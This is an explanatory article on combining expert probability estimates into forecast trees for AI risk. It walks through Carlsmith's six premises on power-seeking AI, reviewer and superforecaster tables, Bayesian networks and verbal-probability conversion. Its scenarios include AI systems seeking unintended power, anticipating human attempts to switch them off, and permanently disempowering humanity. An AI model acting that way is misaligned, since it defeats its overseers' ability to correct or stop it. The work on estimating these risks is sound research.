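# Combining expert probability estimates into forecast trees for AI milestones and risks

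## What a combined forecast tree is, and two sets of expert estimates to work with

A forecast tree is a set of linked questions about the future whose probabilities combine into the probability of one final outcome. Each question is a node, and its possible answers are the branches that leave it. For example, to estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2070, a forecaster might ask whether sufficiently powerful systems will exist by then, whether people will have strong reasons to build them, whether those systems will try to gain power that nobody meant them to have, and whether anyone will stop them. Each question after the first assumes particular answers to the ones before it. A combined forecast tree merges several people's estimates of the probabilities at its nodes.

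The obvious alternative to a tree is to ask each expert for a single number, nicknamed p(doom) in arguments about AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes one speaker who dismisses such answers as "gut feeling". A gut feeling may be right, but it gives other people little reasoning to dispute.

A single total can also hide a disagreement. David Wallace, a philosopher, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team reviewed the same argument about AI risk, and both put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 2%. Wallace thought it only 10% likely that the relevant systems would be feasible by then, but 95% likely that they would do enormous damage if they arrived and proved hard to align. The engineer's estimates for the same two questions were 90% and 10%. News that such systems had become feasible should therefore multiply Wallace's total by about ten but leave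 the engineer's roughly unchanged.

### The probability rules behind a tree

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that A happens if B does. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). If a forecaster gives 60% to some AI milestone by 2040, and 15% to the milestone followed by a serious accident, then their probability of the accident given the milestone is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%.

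The chain rule uses the same relation to build up the probability of a whole path:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If the same forecaster thinks such an accident would have a 50% chance of leading to new legislation, the path from milestone to accident to legislation has a probability of 60% × 25% × 50% = 7.5%. A node's reach probability is the product of all the probabilities before it on the path, which is 15% for the legislation question. Each probability after the first has to be conditional on the earlier events on the path. Multiplying unconditional probabilities gives the right answer only when the events are independent, which is rare for the events in an AI scenario.

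Several paths through a tree can lead to the same outcome. To get the outcome's total probability, the forecaster calculates the probability of each path and adds them up, which is the law of total probability. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives an example in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart", and puts the chance of AI doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. The overall probability of doom is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%.

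Odds and log-odds are sometimes more convenient than probabilities. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are about 1.39 for 80%, −1.39 for 20%, and zero for 50%. Moving from 1% to 2% changes the log-odds about as much as moving from 50% to 67%. This matters when experts disagree about whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in a hundred or one in a million, because those estimates are less than one percentage point apart on the probability scale.

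A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys these rules. If someone gives 65% to an event happening and 45% to it not happening, their probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 110%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument that Wallace and the engineer reviewed comes from Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first released in April 2021. The report covers one kind of disaster, in which AI systems with badly chosen goals seek power over people and succeed. Carlsmith counts the result as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilization could realistically reach.

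The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people, for example what would happen if humans tried to switch the system off. Carlsmith deliberately requires less than human-level ability at everything, and warns that some systems that meet the definition might not be very threatening.

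Here are the six premises in plain words, with the probability he gave each in 2021. All concern the period up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the premises above it.

1. Timelines, 65%. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives, 80%. There are strong incentives to build them. The missing 20% is mostly the possibility that collections of narrow, specialized systems can do the work instead.
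3. Alignment difficulty, 40%. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. High-impact failures, 65%. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and collectively cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. Carlsmith compares that to about six Hurricane Katrinas.
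5. Disempowerment, 40%. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe, 95%. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. The running product falls from 65% to 52%, then to 21%, 13.5%, 5.4% and 5.1%, so alignment difficulty and disempowerment lower the total most, and the last premise barely changes it. Readers can also substitute their own numbers, as Carlsmith invites them to do for timelines. Someone who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and accepts the other estimates gets 7.9%.

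These premises follow a single path through the tree, and the calculation treats every other branch as safe. Carlsmith concedes that this is not quite right, because someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He therefore regards the 5% as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for the paths it misses. The figure excludes disasters in which people deliberately use AI to do harm.

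There are also reasons to doubt the method itself. People asked about the fifth step of an argument may not fully imagine a world in which the first four have come true, and so may treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise lowers the total, whatever its content. Carlsmith takes both worries seriously but notes that asking directly about the conclusion can also bias estimates, by hiding how many separate things have to happen. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to his original estimate. This is weak reassurance, because he was used to thinking in six premises and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

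He did not claim much precision. The total was about 1% when he used low-end guesses for all the premises and about 40% when he used high-end guesses. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

The 5% also no longer reflects what Carlsmith believes. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. He later explained his reasoning in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Dividing 5% by the 65% he had given to timelines gives about 8%, which implied that if he one day faced machines that surpassed humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be 92% confident that things would turn out fine. On reflection, he expected to be "more than 8% scared". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), written as he moved to the AI company, he puts the probability that the technology destroys humanity's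 future in double digits, without the 2070 deadline. The May 2022 note changes only the total, so the six numbers in the report are still those of 2021, and they are the ones to compare with other people's answers.

### The two tables

The first table comes from peer reviews of a draft of the report. Open Philanthropy requested the reviews, and Carlsmith posted them on 16 December 2021 as *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He added reviews by Eli Lifland in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein in July 2023, which brought the total to twelve public reviewers, ten named and two anonymous. They include philosophers such as Wallace and David Thorstad and AI safety researchers such as Nate Soares and Neel Nanda. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it in this form.

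A spreadsheet summarizes each reviewer's main objections, their probabilities for the six premises, and their overall probability of doom by 2070. According to its heading, the overall probability need not be the product of the other six. It can be a direct estimate, meaning a person's own number for the final outcome. The overall probabilities range from 0.00002% (Thorstad), or one in five million, to more than 77% (Soares).

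The second table contains estimates from superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for them to review the report. In September 2022, twenty-one superforecasters, each working alone, completed nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers, with one new question about whether splitting the argument into stages had lowered their estimates. The spreadsheet labels ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Seventeen of the reviews are public.

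Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and other superforecasters joined in. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023, and the median of everyone's final forecasts was 1% for the whole argument. That round also covered the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a separate milestone from APS systems, and the risk of losing control of it. The individual rows show the September 2022 answers, which predate this discussion.

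A few rows show what the data look like, with Carlsmith's own numbers first for comparison.

| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | N/A | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 (the software engineer) | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
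| Superforecaster AI Expert #9 | 90% | 80% | 95% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Superforecaster AI Non-expert #11 | 35% | 85% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 99% | 0.3% |

Even this small sample has a missing estimate and a contradiction. Wallace has no number for the last premise, and Expert #9's six answers multiply to 0.4%, not 15%.

Neither table is a random sample of informed opinion, because Open Philanthropy chose the respondents for the first and Good Judgment's forecasters qualified through their record on other questions. Most of the answers predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now, particularly about timelines. The tables are still unusually good for learning the method, because 33 people answered almost the same six questions and most published their reasons.

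Turning those 33 rows into one number produces a compiled forecast, that is, a forecast that one party assembles from other people's estimates. The compiler has to do the following, roughly in this order:

1. Choose the questions and draw the branches. For these tables Carlsmith has already done most of this.
2. Turn each person's words or survey answers into probabilities.
3. Decide what to do about entries that are missing, vague or contradictory.
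4. Pick a formula for merging several people's probabilities for the same event.
5. Decide how much each person's estimate should count.
6. Either merge the numbers at each node and multiply the results, or multiply each person's own numbers and merge the totals. The two can give very different answers.
7. Show how widely the experts disagree, and how much none of them knows.
8. Check the result against direct estimates and any other evidence.

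## Choosing the questions and drawing the branches

Carlsmith's six premises are only one way to divide up the risk from power-seeking AI. Many people who reject his 5% estimate object to the division as well as to the probabilities he assigned. Someone compiling a forecast tree who understands those objections can draw a better one, or at least see where somebody else's is weak.

### From a final outcome to a set of questions

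A forecast tree starts with the final outcome, which needs a date and a definition that people who disagree about AI would apply in the same way; "AI catastrophe" has neither. In *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the human population falling below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. Carlsmith's outcome is the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070, which could leave billions of people alive. An expert might reasonably give these two outcomes very different probabilities, so a compiler should not combine estimates of one with estimates of the other.

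The next step is to fill in the events that lead to that outcome. Safety engineers have two standard diagrams for this, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. An event tree works forward from an initiating event. In the paper's example, a developer releases a model that can create very convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt it for attacks, whether existing defenses detect the new method, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. Depending on the branch, the result ranges from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. A fault tree works backward from the disaster to its causes. It joins causes with an AND gate if the disaster requires all of them, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. In these terms, Carlsmith's argument is a fault tree with a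 single AND gate and six inputs.

The answers to each question have to be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. "Progress is slow", "governments ban the technology" and "alignment is easy" meet neither condition, because all three could be true, or none of them. Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem, which is one reason they are common. A question about when AGI will arrive needs an "after 2100 or never" answer as well as the date ranges.

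If the final outcome could still happen after a "no" to a yes-or-no question, the "no" branch needs further questions, or its share of the risk has to go into a branch for other routes. For example, Carlsmith's third premise is that alignment is difficult. Even if alignment is easy, it might be slightly expensive, and companies that pay for it might lose out to companies that don't. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) suggests another route, in which somebody unintentionally deploys a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy.

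Eli Lifland's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, but he put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. A tree without the extra branch would omit the five to ten percentage points he assigned to AI catastrophes that the six premises don't cover.

The last step is to write the conditions into the questions. An expert asked "Will AI systems cause more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power?" may give an unconditional answer. A better version begins, "Suppose that by 2070 people can afford to build APS systems, that they have strong incentives to do so, and that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive." This is clumsy, but it reminds the expert which conditions to assume.

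The terms also need definitions. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the questionnaire for Carlsmith's reviewers, warned them that some questions involved "rough subjective probabilities" for "imprecisely operationalized claims". An accountant could check the $1 trillion threshold, at least roughly, but not "strong incentives", so two reviewers who both answered 80% on incentives may have had different things in mind.

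### Chains and networks

Carlsmith's premises form a chain, in which each question applies only if the answer to the one before is "yes". The main alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a question, arrows run from causes to effects, and one cause can affect several nodes. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. A forecaster supplies a probability for each node under every combination of its parents' answers, and software calculates the remaining probabilities.

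A specialist in modeling uncertain reasoning, who was not an AI expert, published a network for the risk from misaligned AGI and introduced it with a small example. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI is feasible and affordable by some date, and an 80% chance that somebody builds it if so. The chance that somebody builds it is then 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%. Now add a second parent: whether people have an incentive to build AGI, with a probability of 60%. If AGI is feasible, the chance that somebody builds it is 90% with the incentive and 5% without it. The total becomes:

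P(built) = 0.30 × (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05) = 0.30 × 0.56 = 16.8%

The drop from 24% to about 17% comes from a contradiction between two sets of inputs, although the modeler presents it as the error from leaving incentives out. The new numbers imply a 56% chance that somebody builds AGI once it is feasible, whereas the old answer was 80%. To keep the 80%, the forecaster would have to put the probability of the incentive at about 88%, and the total would stay at 24%. Adding a parent question never changes the answer of someone whose probabilities are coherent. But people's probabilities are often incoherent, and the extra question is useful because it can help them find the inconsistencies.

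Causes that several nodes share are a more serious problem. If six safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. But the safeguards may all depend on how competent governments and companies are. Say competence is equally likely to be high or low, and each safeguard has a 20% chance of failing if competence is high and an 80% chance if it is low, with failures otherwise independent. Each safeguard still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all six fail is now 0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶, or 13.1%.

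A chain can give the same answer, because the chain rule holds regardless of the causal structure. The forecaster would have to give 50% to the first failure, 68% to the second given the first, 76% to the third given the first two, and almost 80% to each of the last three. Few people would arrive at those numbers by intuition. In a network, the forecaster can make competence a node, draw an arrow from it to each safeguard, and answer much easier questions.

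The modeler's full network has eleven yes-or-no nodes. Some of its arrows have no counterpart in Carlsmith's chain. For example, the incentive to build AGI depends on whether people can recognize the danger. If they can see that a system has bad goals and will escape their control, the probability of an incentive is 1%, and if they can't see it, 80%. The modeler drew the inputs at random from ranges around the central estimates, 10,000 times for each date, and got these results (plus or minus one standard deviation):

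| Event | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AGI | 31.55% ± 10.02 | 58.12% ± 11.63 |
| Misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe | 1.68% ± 1.25 | 6.53% ± 4.32 |
| The same catastrophe, if somebody has built AGI | 5.32% ± 3.42 | 11.22% ± 6.86 |

Two of the inputs to these figures are doubtful, even though the figures look more rigorous than Carlsmith's 5%. Carlsmith's 65% for timelines already covers whether APS systems are both technically possible and affordable. The network has one node for a feasible, affordable build and another for a workable design, each at 65% in 2070, with no arrow between them, so the chance that both are true is 42%. Using the 65% once would raise the 2070 catastrophe figure from 1.7% to about 2.6%. The network also includes a 20% chance that the systems AGI operates in are vulnerable enough for it to cause a catastrophe. The modeler chose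 this number for lack of better evidence and recommended more research on it. The final result is proportional to this number, so using 40% instead would double the forecast.

Networks also need many more numbers. A yes-or-no node needs 16 conditional probabilities if it has four yes-or-no parents, and 32 if it has five. Most of the zeros in this network's final node follow from logic, but the modeler had to invent many of the other entries. Few experts would fill in such a table, and neither of the public tables on Carlsmith's argument contains anything like it.

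### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each one, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had got through four of them. On Silver's numbers, Trump's chance of getting through the other two was 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

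Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took this as an example of a common mistake. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, describes someone who lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and ends up with a small number. He thinks this tends to go wrong for three reasons:

- People fail to condition properly, even when they know the rule. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 in the later contests, not a candidate who had already beaten expectations four times.
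- They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, notes that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight Silver expected in the sixth never took place.
- They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, partly because they have learned to worry about overconfidence. Every extra stage then lowers the total, as Carlsmith recognized, and a motivated skeptic will be tempted to add more.

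The example doesn't support Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should reason this way at all. Arbital concedes that a low probability may have been reasonable in August 2015, and the later market prices are evidence only against the 25%. The multiplication itself follows from a theorem of probability. Commenters on a repost of the essay also objected that the name makes it too easy to dismiss an argument for having several stages, without finding a mistake in any of them. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there had used the method all the time. This is only an anecdote, but those forecasters had a measured record of accuracy.

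Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, applied the criticism to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for the three-step version of the argument. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two, so Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format. By the same reasoning, a ten-step chain, such as the one used in a published estimate of the chance of AGI by 2043, would default to about one in a thousand.

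Soares thinks later probabilities should often be much higher than people expect. If the future passes through the first few stages that somebody named in advance, some underlying cause, like the low competence in the safeguards example, probably makes the remaining stages likely too. He suspected he had not fully allowed for this himself. His quick estimates for the three-step version multiply to 77%, but he got 69% with the six-step version.

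That is direct evidence of the effect, though from one person who was looking for it. Carlsmith's own three-premise check found a slight difference in the opposite direction. Both differences are tiny compared with the gap between the two men's estimates. The number of steps can't explain most of that gap, because Soares thought nearly every premise was at least 90% likely and Carlsmith did not.

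### Does catastrophe need many steps, or does safety?

Soares also raised an objection that shortening the chain would not answer. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires every premise to be true, so one false premise is enough for survival. Soares thinks survival might instead be the outcome that requires several things to go right. In his illustration, which used numbers that were not his own, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem turns out to be fairly easy, and the research community is competent and takes the problem seriously. A cautious person might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5% and the chance of catastrophe 77.5%.

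Lifland made a similar complaint in his review, using an analogy with strategy board games. Good players often think about which positions would put them close to victory. Lifland wanted forecasters to ask, similarly, how humanity could reach a state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers it. Carlsmith's premises instead encourage readers to imagine a particular system or group of systems and ask whether it would succeed. This makes it easy to forget that every other developer, then and later, also has to avoid disaster.

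Carlsmith replied to both of them. He told Soares that some arguments do need many things to happen, and that multiplying probabilities is right for a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The skill lies in finding the subject's real divisions, and a cause that connects several premises should become a premise too. He also thought three premises were close to the minimum for his argument, since advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

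His best reply to the survival argument was that humanity might survive even if one or more of Soares's three conditions failed. For instance, a research community that was not very competent could still solve an easy version of the problem. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance otherwise, the total chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 ≈ 46%, about twice the earlier 22.5%.

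Carlsmith agreed with Lifland that it mattered whether the world could reach a state in which no one deploys such systems, and that his own report could have said so more clearly. But he thought a forecast of good outcomes in general would have to cover too much, including human misuse of AI, mediocre futures and disasters that have nothing to do with AI. Lifland accepted that some of this was out of scope, but still wanted to know which states of the world would be stable enough to prevent the obvious catastrophes.

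Both sides identify the same real error. Carlsmith's chain leaves out catastrophes that happen when a premise is false, and Soares's leaves out survival when a condition fails. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes models in which catastrophe requires every condition, such as Carlsmith's, from models in which any one condition is enough, with Soares's later work as the example. A complete tree can be drawn either way, and a coherent forecaster would get the same total from both.

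When an argument lists many routes to disaster, overestimating each route inflates the total, as TFD points out in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. If five independent routes each have a true probability of 2%, the chance of at least one is 9.6%. Someone who gives each route 10%, because anything lower feels overconfident, gets 41%. TFD adds that people seldom do this calculation openly and more often just say that the case is "disjunctive".

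So a compiler with access to the experts should ask them for both versions, one listing what catastrophe requires and one listing what survival requires. If an expert gets 5% from one and 77% from the other, the compiler should then ask about the branches that each version left out. A compiler can compare Carlsmith's reviewers with the superforecasters question by question only on the catastrophe version.

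### Choosing questions by how much the answers would matter

Carlsmith told Soares that he wanted to experiment with arguments built around factors that could connect several premises, such as how competently civilization responds. These arguments would still leave substantial risk if those factors were absent. McCaslin and colleagues had experts propose questions that can work this way. An event in one of their trees only has to change the forecaster's estimate, even if catastrophe could happen without it.

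Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewee gave a probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then looked for events that were at least 10% likely, sometimes given an earlier event in the tree, and that would change the extinction probability substantially. Interviewers usually asked for a series of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates. For each chosen event, the interviewee gave a new probability of extinction. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the highest-value questions.

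The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions with definite criteria, which can be long. For example, one expert suggested that AI might lock many people out of control over their own lives in some important administrative matter. The finished question has five alternative conditions for 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

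To rank the questions, the researchers used value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of the final outcome. Write U for the final outcome and C for the event in the question. The value of information is:

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D measures the distance between the new probability *q* and the old probability *p*:

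D(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

An event therefore scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot. To compare forecasters who start from very different estimates, the researchers divide each score by its largest possible value, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) with p = P(U). The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about U that the answer would remove on average. A score of 100% would mean that the answer removes all of that uncertainty.

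For example, one superforecaster gave 0.1% to extinction and only 0.5% to the administrative scenario, but said their estimate of extinction would rise to 10% if the scenario came true. Since 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of their total extinction risk came from this unlikely scenario. The question scored 25%, far higher than most questions in the study.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* uses the same measure under its standard name, mutual information. Compilers should also adopt its rule that no question may include the final outcome in its criteria. "Extinction happens and it begins with a cyberattack" would score well, but anyone who could answer it would already know most of what they wanted to find out.

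Rating all 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and colleagues who knew the experts' views well ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. The researchers then ran a longer survey, in which the eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes per question and eleven experts answered only a few questions each. On average, the superforecasters estimated a 0.25% chance of extinction by 2100, and the experts estimated about 17%. The table lists the questions that scored among the top five for either group.

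| Event | Superforecasters' average score | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI causes over a million deaths that no human intended, and the response does little to reduce the risk | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of assets, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
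| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts think small groups will be able to make an extinction-level pathogen cheaply | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

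The superforecasters seem to want evidence of concrete harm, and the experts care more about whether anyone has solved alignment. But the samples are so small that one person can decide a ranking. One superforecaster's score of 25% raised the average on the administrative question from about 0.5% to 3.55%. None of the differences between individual questions were statistically significant.

The question about aligned AGI also combines two outcomes that should have been asked about separately, a mistake that anyone building a forecast tree could repeat. If no aligned AGI exists by 2070, the world could have no AGI at all, or it could be full of misaligned AGI. On average, the experts thought extinction more likely under this condition, whereas the superforecasters thought it less likely. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters pictured a world with no AGI.

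By this measure, the interviews produced better questions than the popular AI questions on the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, such as whether an AI would pass a famous version of the Turing test before 2030. The superforecasters rated both sets, and among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, which were not trying to maximize this score. A high score also doesn't mean that the forecasters are right about what the event would imply, and no one can check that until the questions start to resolve.

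Scores for separate questions aren't enough to build a tree, because the events can overlap or cause one another. The researchers took four of the highest-scoring questions and listed all 16 combinations of yes and no. Seven superforecasters gave the combinations probabilities that added up to 100% and estimated the risk of extinction in each. Their average estimate of extinction, calculated from the whole tree, was 0.94%. This was partly because two of them had become more worried since the earlier survey. They estimated that the risk would be 10.7 times that average if all four events happened and 0.3 times that average if none did. The tree has no missing branches and, unlike Carlsmith's chain, includes some risk in every branch. But each extra question doubles the number of combinations, so it makes sense to rank the questions first and keep only a few.

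### Trees that try to include everyone

Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) tried to cover more of the debate by mapping the main hypotheses in arguments about advanced AI and how they affect one another. It includes hypotheses about how such systems might arrive, how quickly they might improve and how attempts to make them safe might fail. A map like this is a good place to look for shared causes before drawing a smaller tree.

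By contrast, a team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp built an interactive map of the debate over AI doom with only four splits. The splits are whether the danger is driven by AI, whether most of it comes from a single system, whether that system has an internal model of the danger, and whether it expects the danger to occur. Users enter their own probabilities, and the site shows which inputs affect their total most and which disagreements separate them from another user. The team wanted a structure that people would accept whatever they believed about AI, so it used splits that are true by logic. Drawing them led the team to take more seriously the possibility that a well-meaning AI causes a catastrophe by mistake.

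Early readers of the map complained that it left out the questions on which their own estimates depended, such as how hard alignment is, how fast AI will improve and whether governments will agree to a ban. Some also thought that whether an AI understands the danger was irrelevant to the risk. To address this, Agrawal and her co-author suggest letting each person draw their own tree and then assign probabilities to the branches of each other's trees. That would show whether they disagree about the probabilities or about which questions matter. However, a compiler would then have to combine several trees instead of one.

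## Turning statements and survey answers into probabilities

An expert's contribution to a tree might be a sentence in an essay, a percentage in a survey or a guess at a year. The compiler has to convert each of these into an inferred probability, the number entered at the node on the expert's behalf. A mapping rule, such as "read 'likely' as 60–90%", specifies how to convert one kind of source. Each rule should come with an estimate of its error, because some conversions change the number a great deal.

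### Words such as "likely"

Several official bodies define "likely" as a probability range. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% for NATO. If a writer follows one of these scales, the compiler can use its range. Most essays about AI don't follow any scale, so the compiler has to rely on studies of what people usually mean by the word.

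On average, people's readings of "likely" are close to the official definitions. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects results from several decades of experiments. The mean reading was 72% in one study, and the middle half of readings ran from 55% to 85% in another. The match is worse for stronger words. EFSA and the IPCC both start "very likely" at 90%, but *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews health studies in which the average reading was 84%. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* says that people generally read words for high probabilities too low and words for low probabilities too high. Giving people the official conversion table helps only slightly.

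The averages also hide large differences between people, even professionals. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* asked 19 avalanche forecasters in Scotland what "likely" meant in their own bulletins. Ten answered 50% or less, and one thought it meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. This may be because a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche already seems high to a skier. People who write about human extinction may use "likely" in the same way, since a 10% chance of extinction is alarming too.

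People read "possible" as about 37% on average, but *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) notes that their readings split between near zero and near 50%, so few people use the word to mean 37%. When an author writes only that a catastrophe is possible, leaving the entry blank is better than filling in the average.

The other problem is that the average readings of opposite words may not sum to 100%. In the collection of human studies that Petridis and colleagues use as a benchmark, the readings of "likely" and "unlikely" sum to 85%. Suppose one author writes that alignment is likely to succeed, and another that it is unlikely to fail. A compiler who uses the average readings would give success a probability 15 percentage points higher for the second author, though the two may well agree.

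This is a reason to record a range for a word like "likely" instead of a single number, especially if the word appears at several nodes. Suppose an author calls each of three successive steps likely, given the one before. At 72% per step, the whole path has a probability of 37%. At 60% it is 22%, and at 90% it is 73%.

These errors tend to go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out along the path. According to the literature reviews in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people differ from one another in what they mean by a word, but each person uses it fairly consistently. Some studies dispute this, because context also affects the meaning. If the author is equally likely to mean 60% or 90% by the word, and means the same thing at every step, the expected probability of the three-step path is (0.6³ + 0.9³) / 2 = 47%. Using the midpoint of 75% at each step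 gives 42%.

Consistency also suggests that the best way to turn a word into a number is to find where the same author attaches a number to it. Many of Carlsmith's reviewers gave reasons alongside their percentages, so a compiler can often see what a particular reviewer means by "fairly likely". Without such evidence, 60–90% is a sensible default for "likely", with a wider range if the subject is a disaster. Statements such as "less than 1%" are a different problem because they give only a limit.

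### Extracting probabilities with a language model

Reading every relevant essay by hand is slow, so *AMTAIR*, a thesis project, built a system that uses a language model to do it. The model first lists an author's claims and which claims influence others. It then generates a question for every probability the resulting network needs and searches the text for answers. A person can check the network's structure before any numbers go in.

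To see how well people do the same job, the project had two readers with experience in formal logic separately analyze a paper on the risks of near-term AI. They largely agreed about what causes what, but their conditional probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The thesis suggests that a reasonable reader could take the paper's claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" to mean a probability anywhere from 40% to 70%. Each reader needed four to six hours, whereas the software took less than two minutes. The thesis leaves a full test of the software's accuracy to future work.

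In one of the thesis's own examples, the input text includes the sentence "when it rains, we usually don't run the sprinkler", and the system gives the sprinkler a 1% chance of running in the rain. Most people would probably take "usually don't" to mean something more like 10% or 20%. If an author wrote that companies usually don't deploy systems they know to be dangerous, the same coding would cut the estimated risk by a factor of ten or more. *Discussion*, a later chapter of the thesis, proposes modeling "likely" as a range, which would help here as well.

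The model can also introduce errors. Petridis and colleagues tested 19 language models on 11 probability words without any context. The models put the words in the right order but usually gave higher numbers than people do, averaging about 51% for "possible". Petridis and colleagues also cite work by Belem and colleagues, who found that a model reads the same word as a higher probability when it rates the accompanying statement as true. People do this too, but much less. So a model that rates AI takeover as implausible may understate the estimates of people who find it plausible.

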